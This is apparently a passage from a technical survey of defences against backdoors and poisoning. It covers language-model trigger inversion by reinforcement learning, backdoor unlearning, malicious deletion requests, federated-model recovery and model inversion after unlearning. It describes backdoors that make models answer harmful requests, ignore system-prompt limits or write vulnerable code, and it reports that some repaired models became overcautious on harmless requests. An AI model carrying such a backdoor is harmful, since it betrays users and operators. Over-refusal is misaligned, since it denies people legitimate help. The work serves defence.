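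The procedure begins with the poisoned fine-tuning data. The team reversed each example so that the model learned to produce the question from the answer, which gave it practice in going from bad behaviour back to its cause. This was hardly enough by itself. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model received a request it ought to refuse and proposed a phrase that might make it comply. An automatic procedure attached the phrase to ten such requests, ran a frozen copy of the model on them, and recorded the share of bad responses, $R_{\text{ASR}}$. The reward also favoured short phrases through a length score $R_{\text{length}}$:

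$$R = \frac{R_{\text{ASR}} + R_{\text{ASR}} \, R_{\text{length}}}{2}$$

In one run, the true trigger was the word "SUDO". An early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. A later guess that combined "SUDO" with an irrelevant string received 0.833, and the exact word received 0.975. Good guesses were rare at first, so the method stored the best ones and reused them in later steps. Without this store, the reward levelled off at about 0.3.

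For the repair, they attached the five most promising phrases to requests and paired these with safe responses. They mixed the resulting 1,000 or so examples into the original data, which still contained the poisoned samples, and fine-tuned again. For comparison, they ran the same repair with triggers from GCG, a search that changes a phrase piece by piece to provoke the bad behaviour. They also compared it with BEEAR, which looks for the backdoor's effect in the model's internal representations and doesn't need a phrase. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

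| Backdoor | No repair | Trigger proposed by the model | Trigger found by GCG | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 79.39% | 4.74% | 73.87% | 18.23% |
| Ignores limits set by the system prompt | 85.41% | 4.86% | 69.73% | 0.54% |
| Answers harmful requests, clean-label poison | 67.26% | 5.10% | 49.37% | 41.96% |
| Produces gibberish | 100.00% | 4.50% | 100.00% | 2.00% |
| Writes vulnerable code | 53.64% | 0.00% | 36.36% | 48.18% |

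The repair steps in the third and fourth columns were the same, so the difference comes from the quality of the trigger. The generated trigger didn't have to match the real one exactly. For the gibberish backdoor, the model generated five repetitions of a character that the real trigger repeated ten times, and the ASR still fell to 4.50%.

BEEAR did better on two backdoors, but its repair of the gibberish backdoor lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 39.67% to 11.87%. The repair with proposed triggers left that score nearly unchanged, but it lowered scores on XSTest by 10.4 points for the system-prompt backdoor and 16.4 for the clean-label one. XSTest checks, among other things, whether a model refuses harmless requests, so some of the repaired models may have become too cautious.

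The operator can also leave the weights unchanged and use the proposed triggers in a guardrail, a separate model that checks incoming prompts for the same or similar phrases. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the guardrail caught 99.75% of triggered prompts for the first backdoor in the table, 98.38% for the second, 99.25% for the clean-label backdoor, 80.00% for gibberish and 100% for vulnerable code. The best competing detector, BEAT, caught all the triggered prompts for the first backdoor and 90% for gibberish, but under 2% for each of the other three.

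Shen and colleagues assume that the operator knows what the backdoor makes the model do, because the reward has to be based on detecting that behaviour. The operator also needs the poisoned fine-tuning data, since reinforcement learning failed without the reversed examples. The method therefore suits a company that fine-tuned the model itself better than one that downloaded a finished model. It also takes much more computation than traditional defences, although far less than repeating pretraining.

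### Weakening backdoors nobody has found

A repair that didn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour would be much more useful. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied whether removing one backdoor also weakens others in the same model. They tested eight backdoors in six language models with one to eight billion weights. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, turn positive or negative in tone, write in capitals or lower case, or repeat one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words.

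One experiment removed each backdoor by continuing training on ordinary web text, with the backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and the text that followed left unchanged. This taught the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty training steps were enough, or about 84 million tokens at the stated batch size. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting can't explain their removal.

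In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor had almost no effect on the French one. Fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their average attack success rate stayed near 100% after other kinds of backdoor were removed.

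Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing changes inside the model. For each removal, they measured how much every component's activity changed on inputs containing a given trigger, and compared this with the change from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The smaller the distance between the two patterns of change, the lower the remaining ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.929 in this model. The ASR changed little until the distance fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply.

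This distance helps explain the effect after the fact, but an operator can't use it to predict whether an unknown backdoor will disappear. Computing it requires the backdoor's trigger and a model from which the backdoor has already been removed.

Most of these backdoors were added together during a short period of continued training, which could have made them unusually alike. The Gaperon models are a harder test because their French and German backdoors date from the original pretraining. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the team had added later, also reduced the ASR of both language backdoors. Removing a backdoor from one training stage can therefore weaken backdoors from another.

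Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's as well. The evidence doesn't yet support relying on this. All eight triggers had the same form, and the model may simply have learned to ignore strings of three odd words. A trigger made of ordinary words, or one that depends on sentence structure, might survive. An attacker who knew about this defence could also design a backdoor to differ from the ones developers are likely to plant. Using the method as an extra step after removing a known backdoor takes little effort, but a low ASR on the planted triggers doesn't guarantee that other backdoors are gone.

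### Deletion requests from an attacker

A request to delete data can itself be an attack. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. show that an attacker can plant a weak backdoor during training, then activate it by requesting the unlearning of samples that contain no poison.

Inspecting the samples in a deletion request for triggers or false labels is therefore not enough. The operator should first confirm that the requester has a right to have the data deleted, then review the request alongside other recent ones. Many requests from related accounts, or requests concentrated in one class, deserve a closer look, especially if the same accounts supplied training data that is still in use.

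The operator should then carry out the removal on a copy of the model and compare it with the current version before deployment. The comparison should cover overall accuracy, accuracy in each class, and the response to any known or suspected triggers. If the copy behaves worse in a way that the missing data doesn't explain, the operator should search the remaining training data for poison. A valid privacy request still has to be met, so the operator should respond to a suspicious result by repairing the model further before releasing it. The result may also justify taking the old version out of service in the meantime.

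## Retraining or repairing a federated model after excluding clients

The repairs described so far mostly assume that the operator has the training data, but a federated server doesn't have it. Suppose the server has identified 20 malicious clients out of 100. It can reject their future updates, but the backdoor is already in the shared model. The server can ask the other 80 clients to train a new model, or try to repair the old one with saved updates, a little clean data of its own, or help from the clients.

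### Why excluding a client does not undo its updates

An excluded client's old updates remain in the global model because each round adds to the weights from the previous round. If those updates were malicious, they also change honest clients' updates, since honest clients compute theirs on the current global model. In *FedTrident*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2026) criticise existing defences, including an earlier one of their own, for excluding malicious clients without repairing this damage.

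Going back to a model saved before the attack would remove both kinds of influence, but Cao and colleagues note that the server doesn't know in which round the attack began. A participation log shows when each excluded client first took part, but malicious clients may have been present from the start. If the server picks 20 of the 100 clients at random for each round, the chance that the first round includes none of the 20 malicious ones is about 0.7%. If an attacker instead took over honest clients halfway through training, a clean model from the first half exists, but the log doesn't show when the takeover happened.

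The server can't retrain the model by itself, because saved updates are a poor substitute for the clients' data. Cao and colleagues tested this by starting a new model and applying the honest clients' saved updates in order, without contacting the clients. The resulting model did little better than random guessing. The clients had computed those updates for a series of poisoned models, and the new run produces different models.

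### What full retraining costs

The work of retraining can be measured in client-rounds. In each client-round, one client receives the model, computes an update and sends it back. With 80 remaining clients and 2,000 rounds, retraining takes 160,000 client-rounds. If the model is 45 MB, roughly the size of ResNet-18, each client transfers 45 MB each way per round. Over the whole run, that is 180 GB per client and 14.4 TB for all 80. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the uploads alone would take a phone 20 hours.

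The calculation assumes that all 80 clients are still available. Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, that clients can join or leave at any time. If 15 of the 80 have left since the original training, the server can retrain only on the data of the other 65. The new model then lacks the data of 15 clients that nobody suspected, as well as that of the 20 that the server excluded.

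Ng and colleagues also warn about removing clients with rare data, like the rare-disease hospital described earlier. If accuracy falls from 85% to 35% for a group of users that makes up 2% of test inputs, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The operator should therefore compare the old and new models separately for each class and for the people whose clients were excluded. This may require new test data, since the remaining clients may have no similar examples.

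### How FedRecover estimates the missing updates

Much of the later work builds on FedRecover, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2022. FedRecover repeats the whole training run without the malicious clients, but in most rounds the server estimates what each remaining client would have sent. To do this, the server must save the global model and every client's update from each round of the original training. After excluding the malicious clients, it restarts from the same initial weights and runs the same number of rounds with the same rule for combining updates.

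The estimate corrects a client's old update for the change in the model. For example, in a model with a single weight, the weight was 2.0 and a client's update was 0.6 in one round of the original run, but the weight is 1.5 in the same round of the recovery run. In an earlier recovery round, when the client computed its update exactly, the weight was 0.4 below its original value and the update was 0.2 below the original update. The update therefore changes by about 0.5 for each unit of weight, and the server's estimate is $0.6 + 0.5 \times (1.5 - 2.0) = 0.35$.

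For a real model the calculation has the same form:

$$g_t^i = \bar{g}_t^i + H_t^i \, (\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here $\bar{w}_t$ and $\bar{g}_t^i$ are the saved model and update from the original run, $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model, and $g_t^i$ is the update that client $i$ would compute on it. The matrix $H_t^i$ corresponds to the 0.5. It contains the second derivatives of the client's loss, averaged along the straight line from the saved model to the recovered one. With this matrix, the equation is exact for a smooth loss, but the server can't compute the matrix without the client's data. Storing it would also be impractical, because a 45 MB model has about 11 million weights, so the matrix would have about 120 trillion entries for each client.

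The server therefore uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that approximates such a matrix from a few past measurements. The server saves the differences between the new and old models, $\Delta w$, and between the client's new and old updates, $\Delta g^i$, from recent rounds with exact updates. In the experiments, it kept two such pairs per client. L-BFGS uses these pairs to find an approximation $\tilde{H}_t^i$ such that $\tilde{H}_t^i \Delta w \approx \Delta g^i$. The server needs only the product $\tilde{H}_t^i (\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$, which it calculates directly from the saved pairs without writing out the matrix. Each client needs its own approximation. *FLDetector* predicts updates in a similar way with one matrix for all clients, but when Cao and colleagues tried that for recovery, the model's accuracy could fall almost to random guessing.

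Small errors in the estimates can build up over hundreds of rounds, so the server requests exact updates from clients in four situations. The table shows the test error after recovery when Cao and colleagues left out the exact updates in each situation. They tested on handwritten digits and shopping records, using an attack meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. With exact updates in all four situations, the error was 7% on digits and 13% on shopping records.

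| Occasion | When clients compute exact updates | Error without it, digits | Error without it, shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 20 rounds | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Periodic correction | Every tenth round after warm-up | 37% | 35% |
| Abnormality fixing | When an estimate contains an unusually large value | 26% | 14% |
| Final tuning | Last 5 rounds | 9% | 18% |

For abnormality fixing, the server uses the remaining clients' saved updates to set a threshold that at most one in a million of their entries exceeds in any round. It then contacts only clients whose estimates exceed that threshold.

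With these settings, 1,975 rounds fall between the warm-up and the final tuning, and 197 of them are periodic corrections. Each client computes $20 + 197 + 5 = 222$ exact updates instead of 2,000, which cuts its work by 88.9% before any abnormality fixing. In a backdoor experiment on digits, the measured reduction was between 88.5% and 88.9% for every client, so abnormality fixing added no more than about eight rounds. With the 45 MB model, each client would transfer about 20 GB instead of 180 GB. The server would have to make about 142,000 estimates for the 80 clients.

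FedRecover doesn't solve the problem of clients that have left, because the server needs exact updates from a client during the warm-up before it can estimate that client's other updates. Cao and colleagues suggest treating departed clients as malicious and removing them from the run, which again loses their data.

They also prove a limit on how far the recovered model can drift from a retrained one, $w_t$. Let $M$ be the largest error in any estimated update and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss. In each round, training pulls the two models closer together while the estimates push them apart by at most $\eta M$:

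$$\|\hat{w}_{t+1} - w_{t+1}\| \leq \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu} \; \|\hat{w}_t - w_t\| + \eta M$$

Over many rounds, the gap settles at or below $\eta M / (1 - \sqrt{1 - \eta\mu})$, which is about $2M/\mu$ for small steps. With perfect estimates, the gap would shrink to zero. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, plain averaging of updates, and a complete list of malicious clients. A neural network's loss doesn't have that shape, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

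### How close FedRecover comes to retraining

In one comparison, 40 of 100 clients attacked a digit classifier and reached an attack success rate of 100%. Retraining and FedRecover both reduced that rate to 1% with a test error of 7%, but FedRecover saved the clients an average of 88% of the work retraining required. Cao and colleagues report that the two methods gave similar results across four datasets, three rules for combining updates and two kinds of attack.

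They also tested whether the estimates helped by running a control in which the clients computed exact updates in the planned rounds and the server skipped the rounds in between. The next table compares the two versions on digits with 20 malicious clients. Median and trimmed mean both limit extreme updates. Median takes the middle value for each weight, and trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

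| Rule for combining updates | Error, FedRecover | ASR, FedRecover | Error without estimates | ASR without estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 6% | 0% | 52% | 18% |
| Median | 10% | 1% | 68% | 8% |
| Trimmed mean | 9% | 1% | 61% | 15% |

The estimated rounds clearly matter, but the comparison also shows how slow the original training was. Each client processed one batch of 32 images per round with a very small step size, so about 220 rounds were far too few to learn even handwritten digits. A server can reduce communication in retraining by having each client process more batches per round. With 50 batches per round, retraining needed 35% less communication than FedRecover, but more than 30 times as much computation by the clients. FedRecover's advantage is greatest when the clients have little computing power. If the clients are hospitals or banks with their own servers, retraining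 with longer rounds may be the simpler choice.

The saving also depends on how similar the clients' data is. When Cao and colleagues made the clients' data less similar, FedRecover needed a larger number of exact updates to recover from the accuracy-lowering attack. In the most uneven setting they discuss, both FedRecover and retraining had relatively large errors, because the rules for combining updates work poorly on such data even without an attack.

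### When the list of clients is wrong

A malicious client that the server misses can attack again during recovery. Cao and colleagues had missed clients attack in every round in which the server asked for exact updates. Under the accuracy-lowering attack, FedRecover's error stayed close to that of retraining when the server missed up to half of the malicious clients, except with FedAvg, where FedRecover did worse than retraining once the server missed at least 40% of them (eight of 20).

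They attribute the good results to the small number of rounds with exact updates. This is only a partial explanation, because the server also estimates the missed clients' updates from their old ones, which were malicious. Median and trimmed mean can limit the effect of those estimates but FedAvg can't, which may be why it had trouble.

A backdoor attacker can also make up for excluded clients by having the remaining malicious clients multiply their updates by a larger factor. If 20 clients had each used a factor of 10 and eight were left, each of the eight would use 25. In another test, this attack slightly raised the test error with trimmed mean, but the attack success rate remained low.

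Wrongly excluding honest clients, even half of them, also left FedRecover's error close to that of retraining. But both methods lose those clients' data, so their similar errors don't mean that the exclusions did no harm.

### Repairing the model with clean data on the server

A server with some clean labelled examples can fine-tune the poisoned model without involving the clients. Cao and colleagues tried this on digit images, making 100 passes through the clean data, and needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover's error and attack success rate. That is less than 2% of the 60,000 training images, and for digits it would be easy to collect. Private messages or medical scans would be harder to collect, and the server may have turned to federated learning because it couldn't obtain such data.

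The clean examples also have to resemble the clients' data. When the mix of digits in the 1,000 examples differed from the mix in the full training set, the error after fine-tuning was much higher. A server that collects its own examples can't directly check whether they resemble the clients' data, although the clients could report how many examples of each class they hold.

### Reusing or subtracting old updates

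FedEraser, which Gaoyang Liu and colleagues published in 2021, also starts again without the excluded clients but makes a different use of the saved updates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, summarise it as combining the length of each old update with the direction of a new one:

$$\tilde{g}_t^i = \|\bar{g}_t^i\| \, \frac{g_t^i}{\|g_t^i\|}$$

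If a client's old update had length 5 and its new one has length 2, the server multiplies the new one by 2.5. Brief local training may be enough to find a good direction, since the old update supplies the distance. Unlike FedRecover, the method has to get each direction from the clients.

The server could avoid repeating the training altogether by subtracting the excluded client's past updates from the current model. FedTrident does this in a system that classifies road conditions from vehicle cameras. Liu and Papadimitratos begin with the full change that removing client $a$ would make to the training history. If $\Delta w_a^t$ is the change in weights that the client submitted in round $t$, and $M_a$ is the average number of updates that the server combined in the rounds where it accepted one from $a$, their final formula is

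$$w' = w - \frac{1}{M_a} \sum_{t} \Delta w_a^t$$

The sum covers only accepted updates, because the server had already left out the rest. Applying the formula takes little computation, since the server keeps a running total for each client and repairs the model with a single subtraction.

But the formula leaves out a correction term for the removed client's indirect influence on other clients' updates. Liu and Papadimitratos argue that this term is smaller when the server excludes the client early. If the server excludes it later, the repair can move the model further from the right values. Suppose a malicious client has pushed one weight up by 1.0 in total, and honest clients have since pushed it back by 0.6 because the change increased their errors. The weight is now 0.4 too high, and subtracting the full 1.0 leaves it 0.6 too low.

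FedTrident's tests ran for 60 rounds with 100 simulated vehicles, 30 of them malicious. The malicious vehicles relabelled pictures of water-covered roads as dry. With no defence, one network, DenseNet-121, classified 41.12% of water-covered roads as dry. FedTrident reduced this to 6.40%, compared with 5.16% when nobody attacked. The group's earlier system, which detects and excludes clients but doesn't subtract anything, left 10.64%. FedTrident also has a better detector than the earlier system, so the difference between them can't be attributed to subtraction. Unlike a backdoor, the attack had no trigger, and the same repair may work differently on a rule tied to a rare trigger.

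### Pushing the model away from the attack

Zhao and colleagues propose a method called FAUN, which starts from the poisoned model and uses only the last few updates from each malicious client. It assumes that those updates point in a consistent harmful direction. For each malicious client, the server averages the last ten updates to get $\bar{g}^i$. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ that would make the average as harmful as possible, judging by the loss on a small clean dataset:

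$$\delta^{i*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\hat{w}_t - \bar{g}^i - \delta; \, D_{\text{proxy}})$$

The server averages the resulting worst-case updates, $\bar{g}^i + \delta^{i*}$, over the malicious clients and moves the model in the opposite direction while the remaining clients continue training. After ten such rounds, the server stops applying these reversed updates and uses ordinary training to restore accuracy.

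The published formula may have a sign error, which is worth checking before implementing the method. The formula subtracts the worst-case update from the weights. The server also subtracts updates in ordinary training, so the formula as written would repeat the attack instead of reversing it. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe the step as cancelling the malicious influence.

The main comparison used digits, with 20 clients, six of them malicious. The original model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8%. The table gives the results after repair, including those for Crab, an extension of FedEraser that selects which rounds and clients to use.

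| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 |
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 |

Zhao and colleagues found that FedRecover and FedEraser took longer than the retraining they were meant to replace. This is consistent with the 88% saving that Cao and colleagues measured, because Cao's team counted rounds in which clients had to work, while Zhao's team counted seconds. FedRecover moves most of the work to the server, so it can reduce the clients' work and still take longer than retraining. The number of client rounds is probably the better measure for a network of phones with slow connections, while elapsed time matters more for a few well-equipped organisations.

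FedRecover was also more than seven points less accurate than retraining, a much larger gap than in the original experiments. The clients here made five passes through their data in each round, whereas FedRecover's formula describes a single step from the current model. An update built up over many steps is harder to predict with that formula, which may explain part of the gap.

FAUN was faster mostly because it started with a trained model and needed 50 rounds, while the other methods needed 200. At the speed of ordinary retraining, 50 rounds would take about 102 seconds, so the adversarial step probably accounted for about 22 of FAUN's 124 seconds. Two rounds of that step brought the backdoor's attack success rate below 10%, and eight or more brought it below 1%.

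The method also worked on harder data. On CIFAR-10, the ASR fell from 88.2% to 1.3%, compared with 0.2% after retraining, and accuracy nearly matched the retrained model's. On news articles, the ASR fell from 44.2% to 2.7%, compared with 0.7% after retraining. These tests all assumed that the server had found every malicious client. Any client it missed could keep poisoning the model during later rounds of ordinary training.

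### Asking the excluded client to help

Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026), in *f-fum*, divide federated unlearning methods into active ones, in which the client being removed takes part, and passive ones, in which it does not. FedRecover, FedEraser, FedTrident and FAUN are passive. Karimian and colleagues object that passive methods mostly remove whole clients and often rely on resource-intensive, error-prone estimates. An active method can use the client's actual data and can remove only some of its samples.

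Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) designed *FedCARE*, an active method, for deletion requests and also tested it on a backdoor. The server first uses a form of model inversion on the global model to train a generator that produces artificial examples of each class. These examples stand in for the knowledge that the repair should preserve. The server then sends the generator to the excluded client, which performs gradient ascent on its own data to make the model forget that data.

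To limit the damage that plain gradient ascent does, the client computes two directions at each step. One, $g_{\text{tar}}$, raises the loss on the data to be forgotten, and the other, $g_{\text{ref}}$, raises the loss on the artificial examples. If the two conflict, the client removes the harmful part of the first:

$$d = g_{\text{tar}} - \frac{\max(0, \, \langle g_{\text{tar}}, g_{\text{ref}} \rangle)}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|_2^2 + \epsilon} \, g_{\text{ref}}$$

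With $g_{\text{tar}} = (3, 4)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (1, 0)$, the result is almost exactly $(0, 4)$. The step still raises the loss on the unwanted data but, to a first approximation, does not change the loss on the artificial examples.

The remaining clients then train for a few rounds to restore accuracy, which can bring the backdoor back even though their data is clean. With ordinary training, the attack success rate rose to 45.77%, apparently because the model moved back towards its old weights. FedCARE prevents this with two restrictions. The clients train only the final layer, which turns features into a class, and the server removes any part of their combined update that points towards the old version of that layer. The attack success rate was 20.71% with the first restriction alone and zero with both. The final test should therefore come after this recovery training.

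The backdoor test used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with ten clients whose data differed strongly from one another's. The table shows the results for the whole process, and its last column gives the number of arithmetic operations by the remaining clients, in trillions.

| Repair | ASR | Accuracy | Time in seconds | Operations, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0% | 80.01% | 7,892 | 5,660 |
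| FedCARE | 0% | 79.42% | 200 | 189 |
| FedOSD | 0% | 79.31% | 479 | 865 |
| FedSE | 8.71% | 62.72% | 1,381 | 3,430 |
| FedEraser | 12.56% | 78.33% | 1,429 | 2,170 |
| MoDe | 25.87% | 73.45% | 3,438 | 1,720 |
| NoT | 38.64% | 77.66% | 4,023 | 2,770 |

FedCARE was about 39 times as fast as retraining here. Li and colleagues also report a 63-fold speed-up, but that was for removing an ordinary client with no backdoor, which took 125 seconds. Neither the operation count in the table nor the speed-ups cover all the work involved. The operation count leaves out the excluded client's own work, and Li and colleagues report generator training separately.

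FedOSD, which adjusts its updates to reduce conflict with the remaining clients, also removed the backdoor completely. MoDe, which retrains the model with the help of randomly degraded copies, and NoT, which reverses the sign of some weights before fine-tuning, both left an ASR above 25%. These two methods also saved much less time, taking about half as long as retraining. FedEraser was more than five times as fast as retraining in this test but slower in the test by Zhao and colleagues. The two tests differed in the number of clients, the model and the amount of local training, so a single speed-up figure for any of these methods is a poor guide to how it would perform in another system.

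The greater difficulty with FedCARE is that the excluded client has to run it. An attacker who created a fake client has no reason to help remove the backdoor. The attacker could refuse, or return a model with a new backdoor, and the server would be accepting a complete set of weights from a client it had just excluded. An active method makes more sense when the client is a victim. If a contractor poisoned some of a hospital's records, for example, the hospital would want to help, and it could make the model forget those records while keeping its other records in the training data.

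Karimian and colleagues' method, f-Fum, can repair a federated model by having clients alternate between pushing its outputs away from the old ones on the unwanted samples and preserving its outputs on the rest. In their tests, it needed up to eight times fewer exchanges with the server than retraining. They caution that equal numbers of exchanges don't imply equal computation or time, and that their choice of measure for the difference between old and new outputs helped in some settings but gave mixed results in others.

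### What it costs to keep old updates

FedRecover's records are large because the server has to save every client's updates before it knows which clients are malicious. For 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a 45 MB model, the updates take up 9 TB, while the saved global models add only 90 GB. The next table gives the storage for the other methods in the same system, assuming every client takes part in every round.

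| Method | What the server keeps | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| FedRecover | Every update and every global model | 9.1 TB |
| FedEraser | Past updates | Up to 9 TB |
| FAUN | Last ten updates from each client | 45 GB |
| FedTrident | One running total per client | 4.5 GB |
| FedCARE | No past updates | None |

Nine terabytes fits on a single large hard disk, so storage is manageable for 100 clients, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of clients. Cao and colleagues estimate 100 TB for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds, but their estimate is for ResNet-20, a model of only about 1 MB. With a 45 MB model, the same system would need about 4,500 TB. A server that already keeps such records to trace malicious clients, as Jia and colleagues propose, can also use them for recovery if they cover enough rounds.

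The records also create a privacy risk, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a client's data from its updates. Cao and colleagues point out that the added risk depends on when the attacker gains access. An attacker who breaks into the server after training would find the complete history if the server used FedRecover, but nothing if it had discarded the updates. Saving the updates reveals nothing more to an attacker who controls the server from the beginning, because they see every update as it arrives. Encrypting the archive and deleting it after a fixed period would limit the exposure, but the server could not use FedRecover after the deletion. If a client leaves and asks for its data to be deleted, the server should also delete that client's saved updates.

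Secure aggregation is a more basic obstacle because it combines clients' updates so that the server learns only their sum. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, then one client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. If the true updates are 5 and 3 and the random number is 7, the server receives 12 and −4. Neither number reveals the true update, but the sum is still 8. Ng and colleagues hold that secure aggregation should stay active during unlearning and recovery.

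A server that receives only the sum of clients' updates can't check each client's updates for signs of an attack or save the individual updates that FedRecover, FedEraser, FedTrident and FAUN require. Retraining with the remaining clients still works, because FedAvg needs only the weighted sum. FedCARE and f-Fum are also compatible in principle, because the server uses only combined updates from the remaining clients. However, FedCARE requires the excluded client to send its altered model openly.

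One compromise is to divide the clients into fixed groups, apply secure aggregation within each group and save the group sums. Twenty groups of five would reduce the 9 TB of updates to 1.8 TB and hide each client among four others. But the server could exclude only whole groups, so removing one malicious client would also remove four honest ones. If 20 malicious clients were spread at random over the groups, on average only six or seven groups would contain none of them, and the server would have to exclude about 68 clients, 48 of them honest. Smaller groups would exclude fewer honest clients but give each client less privacy.

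## What data removal does against model inversion

How much a deletion protects against model inversion depends on how much of a class it removes. Deleting a whole class, such as every photograph of one person in a face-recognition model's training data, removes what an attack on that class would reconstruct. Deleting one person's samples from a class that many people share leaves the typical member of the class almost unchanged. Deleting poisoned samples that an attacker planted to make the model leak more can also protect the people whose data remains.

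### Removing a whole class

In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) ran an early test of inversion after removal. They trained an image network on handwritten digits, tried to remove everything it had learned about the digit 3, and ran inversion attacks on that class before, during and after removal. The attacker had the current weights but no earlier version of the model. Graves and colleagues ran several attacks on each model and judged the clearest image by eye, because they knew of no good way to measure how recognisable an inverted image is.

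They compared three removal methods. The first, which they call naive retraining, continues training the old model on the other nine digits, so it is really fine-tuning. The second gives every 3 a random wrong label and trains on the result. In the third, amnesiac unlearning, the operator saves the weight change from each training batch and later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the unwanted data:

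$$\theta' = \theta - \sum_{b \in S} \Delta\theta_b$$

Here $S$ is the set of those batches. FedTrident subtracts client updates in much the same way, and neither method accounts for how the subtracted changes influenced later ones.

After ten passes of fine-tuning, the inverted images were still somewhat recognisable as a 3. Random relabelling made them useless almost immediately. Amnesiac unlearning produced dark, jumbled images with a hint of the digit's shape, and these became almost unrecognisable after five to ten further passes over the other digits.

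The test covered one digit in one dataset and had no model retrained from scratch for comparison, but it shows that a model can keep a recognisable image of a class through a good deal of further training on other data. Graves and colleagues recommend amnesiac unlearning for a few samples and random relabelling for larger deletions. If a class makes up a tenth of the data and each batch holds 64 random images, only about one batch in 850 contains no member of the class, so removing the class by amnesiac unlearning would mean undoing almost all of training.

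Random relabelling requires the operator to keep the unwanted data until the removal is finished. Graves and colleagues consider this acceptable because European law allows up to a month to delete data. An operator who has already erased the files needs a method that works without them. Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues proposed one in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (2022). It replaces the missing data with artificial noise images optimised against the model, and they report that it protects well against inversion.

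Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*. They removed one or three of the ten classes from models trained on four image collections, either by retraining from scratch or by one of four faster methods. Their inversion attack started from random noise and used no public images. It produced only noise-like pictures on these networks, even for classes still in the model, so the pictures couldn't show whether removal had worked. The model's confidence could, because it stayed high on the inverted images of the remaining classes and fell markedly on those of a removed class. This suggests that removal takes away what inversion relies on, although an attack that searches among realistic faces would be a harder test.

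The drop in confidence also reveals which class is missing. An attacker who has never seen the original model can produce an inverted image for every class and look for unusually low confidence. With access to the weights and one class missing, this attack correctly labeled 98.45% of classes as kept or removed, averaged over all the removal methods. For models retrained from scratch, the figure was 99.75%, so perfect removal doesn't hide that a removal took place. Accuracy was 91.22% with three classes missing and fell sharply once more than four were gone.

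An attacker who could only send queries scored 77.75% with one class missing and 75.89% with three. By Zheng and colleagues' definition of the score, answering "kept" for all ten classes would score 90% with one class missing and 70% with three, so the 50% chance rate they use for comparison is too low. The query-only results are therefore no evidence of a leak for one class and weak evidence for three. The results with access to the weights are much more convincing.

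If each class represents a customer or an employee, a missing class may reveal that someone has left or has asked for deletion. An operator who retrains could delete both the class's data and its output from the network, which should leave nothing for this attack to probe. Deleting the output would also prevent the model from assigning the removed label. In the tests on handwritten digits, models retrained without one digit still gave that digit's label to 28.30% of its images, compared with under 0.2% on the other three datasets.

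### Removing one person from a class that remains

An inverted image draws on all of a class's samples together, and a very simple classifier shows how little one of them matters. Suppose the model stores the average image $m$ of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. The ideal inverted image is then $m$ itself. If the class has $n$ samples and the operator deletes one of them, $x_i$, the new average is

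$$m' = m + \frac{m - x_i}{n - 1}$$

With 50 photographs, deleting one moves the average by about 2% of the distance between the average and that photograph. Neural networks are more complicated, and a sample with an unusual feature may have more influence. For example, deleting the only photograph that shows a scar might remove the scar from the reconstruction.

Model inversion reveals less about individuals when a class contains many people. Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a skin disease from pictures of 500 patients. An inverted image of the class shows a typical lesion and reveals little about any one patient, whether or not that patient's pictures are in the training set. Deleting one patient's data therefore does almost nothing against inversion, but the risk to that patient was already small. Membership inference is a greater risk to the patient.

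### How removing exposed samples exposes others

An operator might try to reduce such leaks in advance by deleting the samples that are easiest to attack and retraining. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10. Its membership inference attack trains many models on random halves of the data and records each model's confidence on each image. It then classifies an image as part of the target model's training data if the target's confidence on it is closer to that of the models that trained on the image than to that of the models that did not.

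They trained 200,000 models, at about 16 seconds of processor time each, to measure how easily the attack could identify each of the 50,000 images. They then deleted the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new models on the remaining 45,000 and repeated the attack. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

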